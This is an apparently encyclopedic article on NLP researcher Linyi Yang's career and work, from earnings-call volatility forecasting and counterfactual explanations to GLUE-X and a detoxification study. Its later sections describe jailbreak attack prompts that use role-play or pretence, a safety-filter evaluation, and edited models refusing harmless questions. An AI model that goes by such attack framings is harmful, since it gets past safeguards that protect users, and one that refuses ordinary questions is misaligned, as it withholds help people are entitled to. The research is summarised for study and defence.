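# Linyi Yang: career and research from University College Dublin to Westlake University and after

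## Yang's career: Dublin, Hangzhou, London and Shenzhen

Linyi Yang is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to get machines to analyse and produce human language. Yang did doctoral research at University College Dublin (UCD) in Ireland, then worked with Yue Zhang at Westlake University in Hangzhou and with Jun Wang at University College London (UCL). Yang's latest known post is assistant professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, where the Department of Statistics and Data Science's *Faculty* page listed Yang in that role in March 2026.

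Yang's early papers forecast financial risk from what companies write and say. Later ones test language models and try to correct them. Since 2024, much of Yang's work has been on AI systems that carry out research themselves.

### Some basic terms

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time until its predictions fit the examples better. Researchers compare models by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items and scoring rules.

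A high benchmark score can be misleading when the test items come from the same source as the training data. A model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones may rely on habits peculiar to film reviewers, and may then do poorly on restaurant reviews. The restaurant reviews are out-of-distribution for that model because they differ in source or kind from its training data.

A counterfactual is a version of a text edited just enough to change its correct label or a model's prediction. For example, replacing "gripping" with "tedious" in "The plot was gripping from start to finish" changes the correct label from positive to negative. Yang's papers use pairs of original and edited texts as extra training data, to push a model to rely on the words that determine the label. They also use them as explanations, to show a user what change to the text would have changed the model's prediction.

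### Posts and dates

UCD's *Linyi Yang* page gives the doctoral project as "Deep Context in Financial Forecasting and Risk Early Warning". The plan was to connect news, social media and financial reports, extract interpretable relationships between companies and other entities, and use them to predict asset prices and measure risk. The system also had to explain its forecasts with the text behind them. The page is undated and describes the research as "proposed", so it was probably written early in the doctorate.

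The same page lists Ruihai Dong as supervisor. Yang instead names Barry Smyth of UCD on a personal homepage that is also a recruitment notice, *Actively Employing 26 Fall Masters, and PhDs*. Dong and Smyth both co-wrote five of Yang's papers between 2020 and 2022, so they may well have shared the supervision, but neither page confirms it.

Neither page gives a firm date for the doctorate, and the homepage does not mention a first degree. The earliest date on the homepage is 2018, for a best-paper nomination at a conference it abbreviates as CCIS. It also lists a student award in 2021 and an "Outstanding Postdoc Researcher" award in 2022, which suggests that Yang finished the doctorate in 2021 or 2022. Yang had started working with Yue Zhang by then. They first appear together, alongside Smyth and Dong, on a 2021 paper about generating counterfactuals automatically.

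The end of Yang's time at Westlake is easier to date than the start. *OpenR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a technical report from October 2024, still listed Westlake as Yang's affiliation, although its lead author was Jun Wang of UCL. The homepage lists a second postdoctoral award in 2023. It does not name the institution behind either award, but Westlake is the obvious candidate.

After that the affiliations overlap.

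- Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, a paper on automating research and peer review, place Yang at UCL. They first posted the paper in November 2024, but the version with this affiliation cites work from 2025, so it cannot show that Yang had moved by the earlier date.
- Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents*, a survey first posted in June 2025, also give UCL. Their text covers systems released as late as August of that year.
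- Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, give SUSTech.
- Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, a paper from August 2025 on agents that learn from stored experience, give Huawei Noah's Ark Lab in the UK, a corporate laboratory that the homepage's account of Yang's path leaves out.

Yang may have held some of these posts at the same time. Papers also often list the affiliation under which an author did the work, even if the author left months before publication. The papers therefore show a connection with each institution, but not when any post began or ended. An aggregator site gives Yang's title in London as "research fellow", but the papers give no job title for that period, so this remains unconfirmed.

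### Collaborators

Author order helps in judging Yang's part in this work, because in NLP the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. The corresponding author is responsible for the paper. Yang's homepage lists 36 papers from 2020 to 2025. Yang is first author on 11 of them, last author on three, and in the middle on the other 22, sometimes among twenty or more names. Yang's first-author papers date from 2024 or earlier, except for the two-author *ResearStudio* from 2025, while the three last-author papers are all from 2025. This change from first to last place fits a move from doing experiments to directing them.

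Smyth and Dong belong to the first phase of Yang's career. Four of the five papers they both wrote with Yang are about finance, and the fifth is the 2021 counterfactual paper, which tested its method on sentiment analysis. Yang is first author on all five. Dong also co-wrote a 2023 paper with Yang on improving how question-answering models handle unfamiliar subject matter.

Yue Zhang co-wrote 31 of the 36 papers, more than any other collaborator. The papers cover a wide range of subjects, but many are about whether a model gets its answers for the right reasons. In a 2022 paper, Jinghui Lu, Yang, Brian Mac Namee and Zhang used rationales, the phrases in a text that justify its label, to make a model rely less on accidental associations. They combined automatically altered examples with human corrections. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of NLP conference papers, has an author page titled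 *Linyi Yang* with the abstract of a later study of the same kind. Guangsheng Bao, Yang, Zhang and others found that the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes out often does not lead to its answer. Worked examples in the prompt strengthened the link between reasoning and answer, while fine-tuning and training on human feedback weakened it. Making the model larger did not fix the problem by itself.

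Jindong Wang co-wrote 11 of the papers, and Xing Xie co-wrote eight of those 11. Most are large collaborations on evaluation, including a survey of how to evaluate language models and a study of how ChatGPT handles hostile and unfamiliar inputs. Yang is a middle author on most of them but led three, including GLUE-X, a benchmark for out-of-distribution text. Wang, but not Xie, also worked on the paper on detoxification, which means reducing a model's tendency to produce harmful or offensive text.

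Yang then worked on reasoning with Jun Wang. *OpenR* was an open-source attempt to reproduce the methods thought to be behind OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Wang and colleagues treated a solution as a chain of steps and trained a second model, a process reward model, to estimate whether each step was correct given the question and the steps before it. They used these estimates to train the language model and to guide its search among possible next steps. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so the team also produced labels automatically by having a model finish partial solutions many times and using a binary search to find the first wrong step. They reported that combining the reward model with guided search improved results on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, by about 10%. Yang was eleventh of 13 authors, so the project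 is better evidence of whom Yang worked with than of Yang's own ideas.

The ICML paper is better evidence of the latter, since Yang was its last author and one of two corresponding authors, with Yue Zhang. It concerns alignment, which here means training a model to give answers that people prefer. Such training usually needs a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. One way to calculate the penalty is to compare the two models' probabilities for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary at every position, which means about 260 million numbers for a text of about a thousand tokens. Yin and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a long list of features, nearly all of them close to zero. In the model they examined, fewer than 50 of 16,000 features were significantly active. They pooled the features over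 the whole text, kept the largest from each model and penalised the squared difference. Since the original model never changes, they could compute its half of the comparison once, in advance.

The method needed 17.6% less computation than a rival that uses the full comparison. The gain in quality is a little less clear, because the improvement in win rate (the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins) is given as above five percentage points in the abstract but up to five in the introduction.

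Yang's main partners in the work on automated research are Minjun Zhu and Yixuan Weng, who were both at Westlake when they wrote *CycleResearcher*. They worked with Yang and Yue Zhang on that paper, on a system for reviewing papers, and on a study of fitting language models to individual personalities. Weng is also Yang's only co-author on *ResearStudio*. A younger group has since formed around Yang. Yang's homepage lists Huichi Zhou, first author of *Memento*, as a research assistant and advertises doctoral places for autumn 2026.

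### Awards and professional service

Yang's honours are self-reported. The most selective is a 2021 special award for Outstanding Self-financed Students Abroad, which goes to Chinese students who pay for their own studies in another country. According to Yang's homepage, there were 50 winners, one of them in Ireland.

Yang also reports serving as an area chair, who oversees reviews for a batch of submissions, at the conferences ICLR, ACL, EMNLP and CIKM. In 2023 Yang helped organise a special issue on evaluating large language models for the journal *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* with Jindong Wang and Qiang Yang. Both also co-authored the evaluation survey, which appeared in the same journal. Outside the university, Yang has taught tutorials on evaluation and a six-hour session at the 2024 RL China meeting.

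Yang's homepage is mostly reliable but imprecise in places. It lists the EMNLP role under 2022 on one line and 2023 on another. It also gives a total of more than 40 papers at leading conferences, but the 36 it itemises include journal articles, workshop papers and a preprint. The papers are easy to confirm, and many are in the *Linyi Yang* listing. Yang is the only source here for the award and the journal role.

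### Public statements and a shared name

The homepage lists talks at universities and laboratories from 2022 to September 2025, with places and dates but no titles. It describes Yang's interests as "AI co-scientists", better reasoning in language models and open-ended exploration driven by curiosity. It contains no statement on AI safety or governance, so Yang's views on those subjects have to come from the papers, nearly all of which present the joint views of several people.

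*ResearStudio* comes closest to a personal position, because Yang is the first of its two authors. In the abstract, as given in the *Linyi Yang* listing, Yang and Weng object to research agents that run in a "fire-and-forget" mode, in which a user who spots an error can do nothing until the run ends. They built a system that a person can pause, correct and restart, and wrote that they hoped to encourage "safe and controllable research agents". Weng and colleagues were also cautious in *CycleResearcher*, which opens with a warning, in capitals, that they were not advocating the use of language models to write papers. Both remarks concern research tools and don't amount to a view on how governments or companies should handle AI.

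Other researchers also publish as Linyi Yang, and it is unclear whether this Yang co-wrote *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, a 2026 paper by Yuan Xin, Dingfan Chen, Linyi Yang, Michael Backes and Xiao Zhang. The paper tests jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, against the filters that companies place around their models. It finds that nearly every attack is caught by at least one filter. If this Yang did co-write the paper, it would be Yang's most direct safety research.

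The paper appears on a preview version of the *Linyi Yang* page labelled "unverified". The label is weak evidence either way because it covers the whole page, including GLUE-X and other papers that are certainly Yang's. The co-authors are more informative. None of the other four shares any other paper with Yang in the archive or on the homepage. But *CreativeBench*, another 2026 paper on the same page, lists Zihan Wang and Lam Nguyen, two names that also appear among the homepage's research assistants. The homepage's own list of papers stops in 2025, so it can't settle whether the paper is Yang's.

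An email address identifies an author more reliably than a name does. The homepage, *CycleResearcher* and the ICML paper all list the same address, which links the Dublin graduate to the London and Shenzhen affiliations. The jailbreaking paper should not count as Yang's without a matching email address or a fitting affiliation.

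## Forecasting financial risk from text and explaining the forecast

Large listed companies in the United States usually hold a conference call when they publish quarterly results. Executives present the figures and then answer analysts' questions. Several of Yang's financial papers, which grew out of the doctoral project at UCD, use the words and audio of these calls to predict volatility, which is how widely the share's returns vary over the next 3, 7, 15 or 30 days. Volatility measures risk but ignores direction, so it can be high whether the share price rises or falls sharply.

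### Measuring volatility

The papers use the logarithm of the standard deviation of daily returns:

v = ln √( [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (rₙ − r̄)²] / n )

Here n is the number of days, rᵢ is the return on day i (the change in closing price as a fraction of the previous close) and r̄ is the average return. Suppose a share returns +1%, −2% and +1% over three days. The average return is zero, and the squared returns are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0001, which average 0.0002. The square root is about 0.0141, or 1.41%, and its natural logarithm is about −4.26.

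The papers score forecasts by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual values. These values are on a logarithmic scale, where equal differences represent equal ratios, so an error of 1 means that forecasts typically miss the true volatility by a factor of about 2.7, and an error of 0.16 means a factor of about 1.5.

### The HTML model

*HTML* (Yang, Ng and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model called Hierarchical Transformer-based Multi-task Learning. An earnings call runs to about 150 sentences, more than the language models of the time could process at once, so the model first processes the text within each sentence and then across sentences.

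1. BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, converts each word of a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). HTML averages these into one vector for the sentence.
2. An audio program called Praat measures 27 features of the matching sound clip, including pitch, intensity and jitter, a small irregularity in the voice.
3. HTML combines the text and audio features of each sentence and adds information about the sentence's position in the call.
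4. A second, much smaller transformer processes the sequence of sentences. A transformer is a network that updates each item in a sequence according to its relation to all the others, so an executive's answer late in the call can affect how the model represents an earlier claim.
5. HTML averages the results and makes two predictions from them: the volatility over the next n days, and the size of the price move on day n alone.

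Only the first prediction matters to the user. The model is also trained on the second because learning two related targets makes it less likely to overfit a small dataset. A weight balances the two, and the team tuned it separately for each period.

The dataset was small because only 576 of the original 2,243 calls, made by S&P 500 companies in 2017, had audio that lined up well with the transcript. The team trained on the earliest 70%, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the last 20%, about 115 calls. They compared HTML with models that used past prices, text alone, or text and audio. The best of these was MDRM, an earlier model that used text and audio. The table gives some of the mean squared errors, where lower is better.

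| Model | Input | 3 days | 7 days | 15 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (LSTM with attention) | Past prices | 1.852 | 0.470 | 0.308 | 0.231 |
| MDRM | Text and audio | 1.371 | 0.420 | 0.300 | 0.217 |
| HTML | Text | 1.175 | 0.372 | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| HTML | Text and audio | 0.845 | 0.349 | 0.251 | 0.158 |

Yang and colleagues reported that HTML cut MDRM's error by 17% to 49%. These figures use the better version of HTML for each period, which was text and audio for 3 and 7 days and text alone for 15 and 30 days. Audio made a statistically significant difference only at three days, where the forecasts were still off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 3.2 for MDRM. The second target helped in most settings. Without it, the three-day error with text and audio was 1.087.

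### More calls and a better grasp of numbers

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *MAEC*, released a dataset six times as large, with 3,443 calls by 1,213 companies between February 2015 and June 2018. Jiazheng Li and Yang contributed equally, and Yang was the corresponding author. Matching each sentence to its audio was the hard part. The team started with 9,383 recordings and transcripts, kept only what managers said, and used alignment software to cut the audio into sentences. They rejected any call in which the software assigned a sentence less than 0.7 seconds, since that usually meant a mismatch. This rule removed most of the calls.

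HTML did less well on the new data. Its three-day error was between 1.065 and 1.160, depending on the year, against 0.845 on the 2017 calls. It still had the lowest error in 11 of 12 comparisons, but MDRM had a lower error on seven-day forecasts for 2016. Li and colleagues suggested that HTML's errors were higher because MAEC includes smaller companies, whose shares are harder to predict, and because many companies in the test set differed from those in training. The second reason became more important later because it raises the possibility that the model was partly learning about particular companies.

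The next model, *NumHTML* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022), addressed a different weakness. Language models like BERT process "$9.8" and "$9.9" as text and have no built-in way to tell which is larger. Before using any share prices, Yang, Li and colleagues trained the sentence encoder on two extra tasks: labelling each number as money, a date, a percentage or something else, and picking the largest of five numbers of the same type. This training raised accuracy on the second task from 88% to 94%.

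NumHTML also changed the main target to whether the share price would rise or fall, and made volatility the secondary one. Its gains over the best earlier system were small. On three-day movements, it scored 0.325 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.321 for the earlier system. On seven-day movements, it did slightly worse. Without the number exercises, its three-day score fell to 0.282.

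In a trading simulation, NumHTML made $77.81 and the rival made $75.73, while buying every share made $36.59. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the simulation ignored transaction fees and traded one share of each company at a time, which gave expensive shares more weight. Random trades, which should break even on average, lost $25.78, so luck alone can move the result by far more than the $2.08 difference between the two models.

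### What executives say, or which company is speaking

Some companies' shares are always more volatile than others after results come out. A model that recognised Tesla from its transcript could forecast high volatility without using any new information from that quarter's call. Yu, Liu and He (2024), in *Same Company, Same Signal*, tested whether such models work this way.

They first built a forecaster that uses no text and needs no training. Its forecast for a company is the average volatility that followed the company's earlier results. On the 2017 calls, its average error across the four periods was 0.349, or 0.296 after they added five years of older price records. The published average errors were 0.40 for HTML with text and audio and 0.31 for NumHTML. An even cruder forecaster, which averaged past results from all companies together, had an error of 0.399, matching HTML. On the MAEC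 calls from 2016, its error was 0.230, compared with 0.556 for HTML.

A trained model doing so much worse than a nearly fixed guess would be surprising, and differences in the data may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues used 559 of the 576 calls, and their formula starts the period on the day of the results, a day earlier than HTML's. They also found that neither of the older datasets records whether a company published before the market opened or after it closed. The largest price move usually comes on the first trading day after publication, so starting on the wrong day can miss it. HTML did keep one clear advantage at 15 days, where its text-only version had an error of 0.153, against 0.201 for the company average with the longer price history.

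For a cleaner test, the team built DEC, a dataset of 1,800 calls, 20 from each of 90 companies between 2019 and 2023. They used recent language models to turn the transcripts into vectors and trained a small network to predict volatility from them. They then replaced the transcript vectors with random ones. In one version, all of a company's calls shared the same random vector, which identified the company but contained no information about the individual calls. In the other version, each call had a different random vector.

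| Input to the forecast | Average error on DEC, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|
| Company's own past average | 0.252 |
| Transcript vectors | 0.260 to 0.269 |
| One random vector per company | 0.265 |
| Past average of all companies | 0.307 |
| One random vector per call | 0.323 |

The transcripts did no better than random labels for companies. Forecasts from models that could identify the company also correlated strongly with the company's past average (mean correlation 0.847). This is good evidence that those models learned little from what executives said in a particular quarter.

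Yu and colleagues did not run Yang's models, HTML and NumHTML, on DEC, but quoted their published errors on the older datasets. They also left out audio, which accounted for much of HTML's three-day gain, although an executive's voice might identify a company as well as its wording does. HTML did worse on MAEC than on the 2017 test set, which fits their explanation, because companies in MAEC had fewer earlier calls in the data used to build the model (an average of 0.6 to 0.8 in 2015 and 2016, compared with 1.6 for the 2017 test set). But the smaller companies in MAEC could also account for the worse results.

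HTML's original comparison can't answer the question either, because none of the price-based models in it used a company's own volatility after earlier calls. Yang's papers show that HTML improved on other text-and-audio models, but not that the content of a call adds much to what can be predicted from the company's past.

### Explaining a prediction by changing the text

HTML's forecasts also come without explanations. In *Multi-Domain Transformer-Based Counterfactual Augmentation for Earnings Call Analysis*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) criticised it as a black box, impractical for high-stakes financial use. They replaced sentences in earnings calls with news sentences on the same topic and looked for replacements that turned a correct volatility prediction into a wrong one.

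Yang had already worked on explanation for a different task, predicting from a news item whether a rumoured merger or acquisition would go through. In *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, Yang, Kenny and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to make this prediction. They used 4,098 items, tested on 500 from 2017 to 2019, and excluded articles published after the deal's announcement or less than a day before it.

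The best classifier was right 89.4% of the time. Twenty-six finance and economics academics and doctoral students scored 64% on similar cases, though they had not studied thousands of labelled examples first. During training, the team added small disturbances to the word vectors, chosen to make the classifier's task harder, but this raised the best model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Words such as "announced" and "agreement" pushed the classifier towards predicting a completed deal, while "talks" and "could" pushed it the other way. It seems to have relied heavily on how definite the reporting sounded.

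To explain a prediction, the method first removes words one at a time and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It treats a negated phrase such as "not closing" as a unit. Starting with the most influential word, it then masks each word and uses a language model to suggest replacements. It keeps only those that push towards the opposite outcome, and continues until the prediction flips. If replacement fails, it can delete or insert words. In one case, changing "considering a merger" to "announcing a merger" flipped the prediction. In another, changing the price of a stake from €3 billion to €3 million flipped it, which shows users that the classifier relies on the size of a deal as a clue.

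The team found at least one such edit for all 500 test items. Five finance experts each rated 20 explanations on a five-point scale. The new method scored 4.35 for plausibility and 4.00 for reasonableness. HotFlip, an earlier method that swaps words without checking that the result reads naturally, scored 2.00 and 3.15. Because the new method checks each flip against the classifier, its explanations are accurate about what would change the classifier's output. In this trial, the team did not test whether the explanations help anyone decide when to trust the classifier.

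Researchers now also ask language models to explain their own outputs in this way. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a film review and must then edit it just enough to reverse that label. In the example given with the prompts, the model replaced almost the whole description of the film, whereas Yang's word-by-word search is designed to stop at the first change that works.

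### Counterfactuals as training data

The same edits can also help train a classifier. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) took 1,707 film reviews and generated versions with the opposite sentiment. Earlier researchers had paid people to write such reviews. Yang and colleagues automated the work by removing or replacing the most influential sentiment words, then discarding any edit that strayed further from the original than any human edit had.

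The extra data raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 87.4% to 90.6%, compared with 88.5% for the human-written versions. The gains on out-of-distribution text were larger:

| BERT's training data | Amazon reviews | Twitter | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| With human-written counterfactuals | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| With automatic counterfactuals | 84.7% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
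| With automatic counterfactuals that failed the similarity check | 79.5% | 73.8% | 79.0% |

The paper describes the original training set as 1,700 reviews in one place and 3,400 in another, with identical scores, so some of the gain might come from having more data. The last row suggests that extra data accounts for only a small part of the gain, since the rejected counterfactuals were just as numerous but helped only slightly on Twitter and made results worse elsewhere. The model also gave less weight to irrelevant words. In one review, the influence of "film" on the prediction dropped from 0.446 to 0.019, while that of "superb" rose from 0.213 to 0.627.

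Larger models gained less. Accuracy on film reviews rose by only 0.6 points for a larger version of BERT and fell by 0.4 points for XLNet, another large model. The method also depends on explicit sentiment words, so it handled sarcasm poorly, such as "Watch this only if someone has a gun to your head".

### Consistency under rewording

Another way to test a model is to reword a text without changing its meaning and check that the prediction stays the same. Yang, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Measuring Consistency in Text-based Financial Forecasting Models*, built a tool called FinTrust to do this for financial forecasts. They found that the consistency of leading models was poor, and Yang and colleagues concluded that current text-based methods were unsuitable for robustly predicting market information. That is a harsh verdict on a field Yang had helped to build. It also complicates the company-recognition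 explanation, because a model that relied only on a company's identity should not be thrown by rewording that left the identity clear. (*FinTrust* (2025), a broader benchmark of trustworthiness in finance, is a separate project.)

Later studies have examined other kinds of consistency, using newer language models. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, gave three OpenAI models identical financial inputs, including earnings calls, 50 times each, and found that how well the answers agreed depended on the task. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that consistent answers to financial questions are more likely to be correct, but that nearly all answers are highly consistent, including many of the wrong ones. Checking for consistency can therefore catch some unreliable forecasts, but a model that passes still has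 to be tested against what the market did.

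## Testing language models on unfamiliar data and removing toxic behaviour

A film-review classifier that Yang helped to build treated the title "Soylent Green" as a sign of praise, an accidental cue that does not help with other kinds of text. Yang's 2021 counterfactual work addressed such cues by automatically rewriting reviews so that their labels changed. In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) instead changed words that should not matter and kept the label the same. Lu and Yang contributed equally to the paper.

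### Showing a classifier which words matter

Annotators marked each review's rationales, the phrases of up to three words that justify its label. A program kept these phrases and replaced 5% of the other words with alternatives from a language model. It made seven altered copies of each of 50 reviews, which gave 350 extra training examples.

In a second round, the team listed the phrases the trained classifier relied on most, and annotators looked for mistakes. Where the classifier relied on an irrelevant phrase, the team made copies with that phrase replaced, such as "Gang Orange" for "Soylent Green". Where it missed a real reason, they added the sentence containing that reason as a new example.

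In the first round, a classifier trained on the 50 reviews and their altered copies was right on 80.54% of tweets, against 71.17% for one trained on all 1,707 labelled reviews. Most of that gap appeared even without the altered copies. Training on the 50 reviews alone gave 77.28%, probably because a model that sees fewer film reviews adapts less closely to them. Adding copies with words replaced at random, including words in the rationales, gave 79.20%. Protecting the rationales therefore added about 1.3 points on tweets, which is less than the typical variation between the ten training runs. On film reviews, the classifier trained on the full set did better, with 93.23% against 90.16%.

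### GLUE-X and the drop on unfamiliar text

GLUE is a benchmark of language tasks on which more than 20 models had outscored people. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), with Yang and Shuibai Zhang as joint first authors, kept GLUE's training data but tested the models on text from other sources. The eight tasks included judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The published version (Yang et al., 2023) includes 13 of these out-of-distribution datasets, while a version of the preprint includes 15.

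The team tested 21 models and fine-tuned 19 of them. The fine-tuned models' average score fell from about 84 on GLUE to 67 on the new data, a relative drop of 20.05%. The score of the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62. The score for people who had seen only a few examples from the original data fell from 87.10 to 80.14.

The drop varied widely between tasks. ELECTRA-large scored 94.67 on unfamiliar sentiment data, slightly above the human score of 92.36, but only 37.85 on grammar, where people scored 58.98. Without the grammar task, it trailed people by an average of 3.3 points rather than 5.5. The human scores on three other tasks were also provisional, so the size of the human lead is less certain than the finding that models did worse on new data.

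A model's design seemed to matter more than its size. The team tested three sizes of Google's T5 model. The largest had 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet their relative drops were 16.98% and 18.57%. The team also compared the words models relied on with the rationales people marked. RoBERTa-large came third for accuracy on unfamiliar data but had the lowest overlap with human rationales on sentiment, so good accuracy on new data did not guarantee that a model was using the reasons a person would give.

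The 19 models were from an earlier generation, and the largest had fewer than 0.8 billion parameters. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan et al., 2023) added five large language models to a similar comparison. Smaller fine-tuned models did better on familiar data when they had enough training examples, but large models given examples in the prompt did better on unfamiliar data. Both kinds still had trouble with some tasks. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) still described unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for the field.

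Newer models are harder to test on unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues noted that it is unclear what counts as out-of-distribution for a model like ChatGPT, because its developer does not disclose the training text. That text may well include public Amazon or Yelp reviews.

Chat models also write free-form answers, which cannot be scored against a fixed list of correct labels. Yang was a middle author on two tools for assessing such text. PandaLM is a language model trained to compare two answers to the same instruction and pick the better one. Fast-DetectGPT estimates whether a machine wrote a passage by checking whether its words are more probable than the alternatives a language model would offer.

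### SafeEdit: a benchmark for harmful requests

A chat model may refuse a harmful question asked plainly but answer the same question inside a role-play or a made-up experiment. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a trained model's parameters to alter one behaviour while leaving the rest as it was. Researchers at Zhejiang University led the project, and Yang was eighth of the paper's ten authors, so it is weak evidence of Yang's own ideas.

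The team first built a benchmark called SafeEdit. They had GPT-4 write 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories such as illegal activity, privacy and physical harm. They also collected 48 attack prompts, texts designed to get a model to answer such questions. Most came from public sources, and 38 relied on some kind of pretence. Each test item combines a question with an attack prompt and comes with a safe answer from GPT-4 and a usually unsafe one from an older OpenAI model.

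To score the results, the team trained a classifier on 1,800 hand-labelled answers, and it agreed with human labels about 97% of the time. After editing a model with one item, they tested it on that item and in four new situations:

- the same question without an attack prompt
- the same question with a different attack prompt
- a different question with the same attack prompt
- a different question with a different attack prompt

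### How DINM edits a model

The team's editing method is called Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), after the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far. DINM runs a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack through the model and picks the layer where their hidden states are furthest apart:

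ℓ* = argmaxₗ ‖ hₗ(safe) − hₗ(unsafe) ‖₂

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, and the double bars denote the length of the difference between the two vectors. In Mistral-7B, this formula picked the last layer, the 32nd, for all 1,350 test items. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it picked the 29th layer for 1,147 of the items and a later layer for the rest. Hidden states often grow larger in later layers, so a raw distance may favour those layers for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

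DINM then changes a single weight matrix in the chosen layer, the second of the two in its feed-forward block, and freezes every other parameter. It adjusts this matrix in ten small steps to reduce a combined loss:

L = c·E + K

E = −log P′(safe answer | attack, S)

K = KL( P′(· | ordinary question, S) ‖ P(· | ordinary question, S) )

P is the original model and P′ is the edited one. E is small when the edited model is likely to give the safe answer to the attack. K measures how far the edited model's word probabilities for an ordinary question have moved from the original's. The constant c, which the team set to 0.1, balances E and K. S is a short instruction that DINM adds to the end of every request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The method needs only one attack with its safe and unsafe answers, plus one ordinary question.

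### What the edit gained and what it cost

| Measure | LLaMA2-7B-Chat before | After | Mistral-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, average of the four new situations | 43.51% | 86.74% | 47.30% | 96.84% |
| Safe answers, new question and new attack prompt | 21.15% | 77.54% | 48.70% | 93.59% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 55.15% | 53.37% | 51.24% | 47.53% |
| Summary quality (word overlap with a reference) | 22.29 | 20.22 | 16.43 | 13.01 |
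| Fluency (lower means more repetition) | 6.66 | 5.28 | 5.34 | 4.58 |

The averages in the first row include plain questions and attack prompts already used in the edit. The second row is a stricter test of unseen attacks, and the gains there are still large.

Mistral's summary score fell by about a fifth, although Wang and colleagues called the side effects relatively minor. Some edited models also refused harmless questions. When asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court, they typically apologised and replied that they had no opinions. Many safe answers repeated the same sentence over and over.

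The drop in Mistral's trivia score also depended on which example the team used for the edit. Three different examples led to scores of 36.56%, 44.56% and 47.53%, and the table above gives the highest.

Even so, DINM did less damage to Mistral than the usual alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on many pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a separate test set, Mistral gave safe answers 93.70% of the time after DPO and 97.12% after DINM, but DPO cut its trivia score to 6.12%, while DINM left it at 42.88%. The comparison for LLaMA2 is less clear because the paper gives two figures for DINM's average over three runs, 92.20% in the main text and 88.23% in the appendix. DPO scored 84.20%.

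An edit based on one category of harm also protected against the others. On Mistral, safe answers stayed above 95% in every category, whichever one the edit was based on. The team suggested that different kinds of harmful request trigger the same region of the model. Alternatively, the edit may make the model refuse more often in general, which would also explain why it refused harmless questions.

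### How much of the gain comes from editing

DINM both edits the model and adds an instruction to every request, so its results reflect two changes. The team separated their effects by removing one part at a time. The table gives Mistral's average over five measures, one for the item used for the edit and four for the new situations.

| Version | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 46.10% |
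| Added instruction, no edit | 71.64% |
| Edit, no added instruction | 80.33% |
| Instruction and edit to layer 1 | 67.88% |
| Instruction and edit to layer 15 | 76.73% |
| Instruction and edit to layer 31 | 77.57% |
| Full method (layer 32) | 96.55% |
| Full method without the penalty on changed ordinary answers | 97.40% |

The instruction alone accounts for about half of the total improvement. Because DINM includes it, the model with the instruction is a fairer baseline for the edit than the original model. Against that baseline, the edit adds about 25 points instead of 50. But the instruction without the edit also lowered Mistral's trivia score from 51.24% to 40.82% and its summary score from 16.43 to 13.25. With the edit but not the instruction, the summary score was 17.61, so the weaker summaries seem to come mainly from the instruction.

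The choice of layer matters. Editing layer 1 was worse than not editing, and editing layer 31 was far worse than editing the adjacent layer 32. Layer 32 is the last layer and acts most directly on the words the model produces, so it may just be the easiest place to change them. These results therefore do not show that toxicity is stored there.

### Whether DINM erases toxicity

Wang and colleagues also argued that DPO and ordinary fine-tuning steer a model around its toxic region, which a new attack could still exploit, while DINM makes the region itself less toxic.

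To test this, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to recognise toxic online comments. They measured how closely the weights in the edited matrix pointed in the probe's "toxic" direction. DINM reduced this measure of toxicity by 2.72% without any shift in the signals entering the matrix. DPO and fine-tuning barely changed the measure but shifted those signals considerably.

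The last result follows from DINM's design, which freezes everything before the matrix, so the signals entering it cannot change for the same input. The 2.72% reduction is small compared with the rise in safe answers from 47% to 97%. The probe may also be measuring the wrong thing, because it was trained on abusive comments, and a calm, polite guide to committing fraud might not resemble one.

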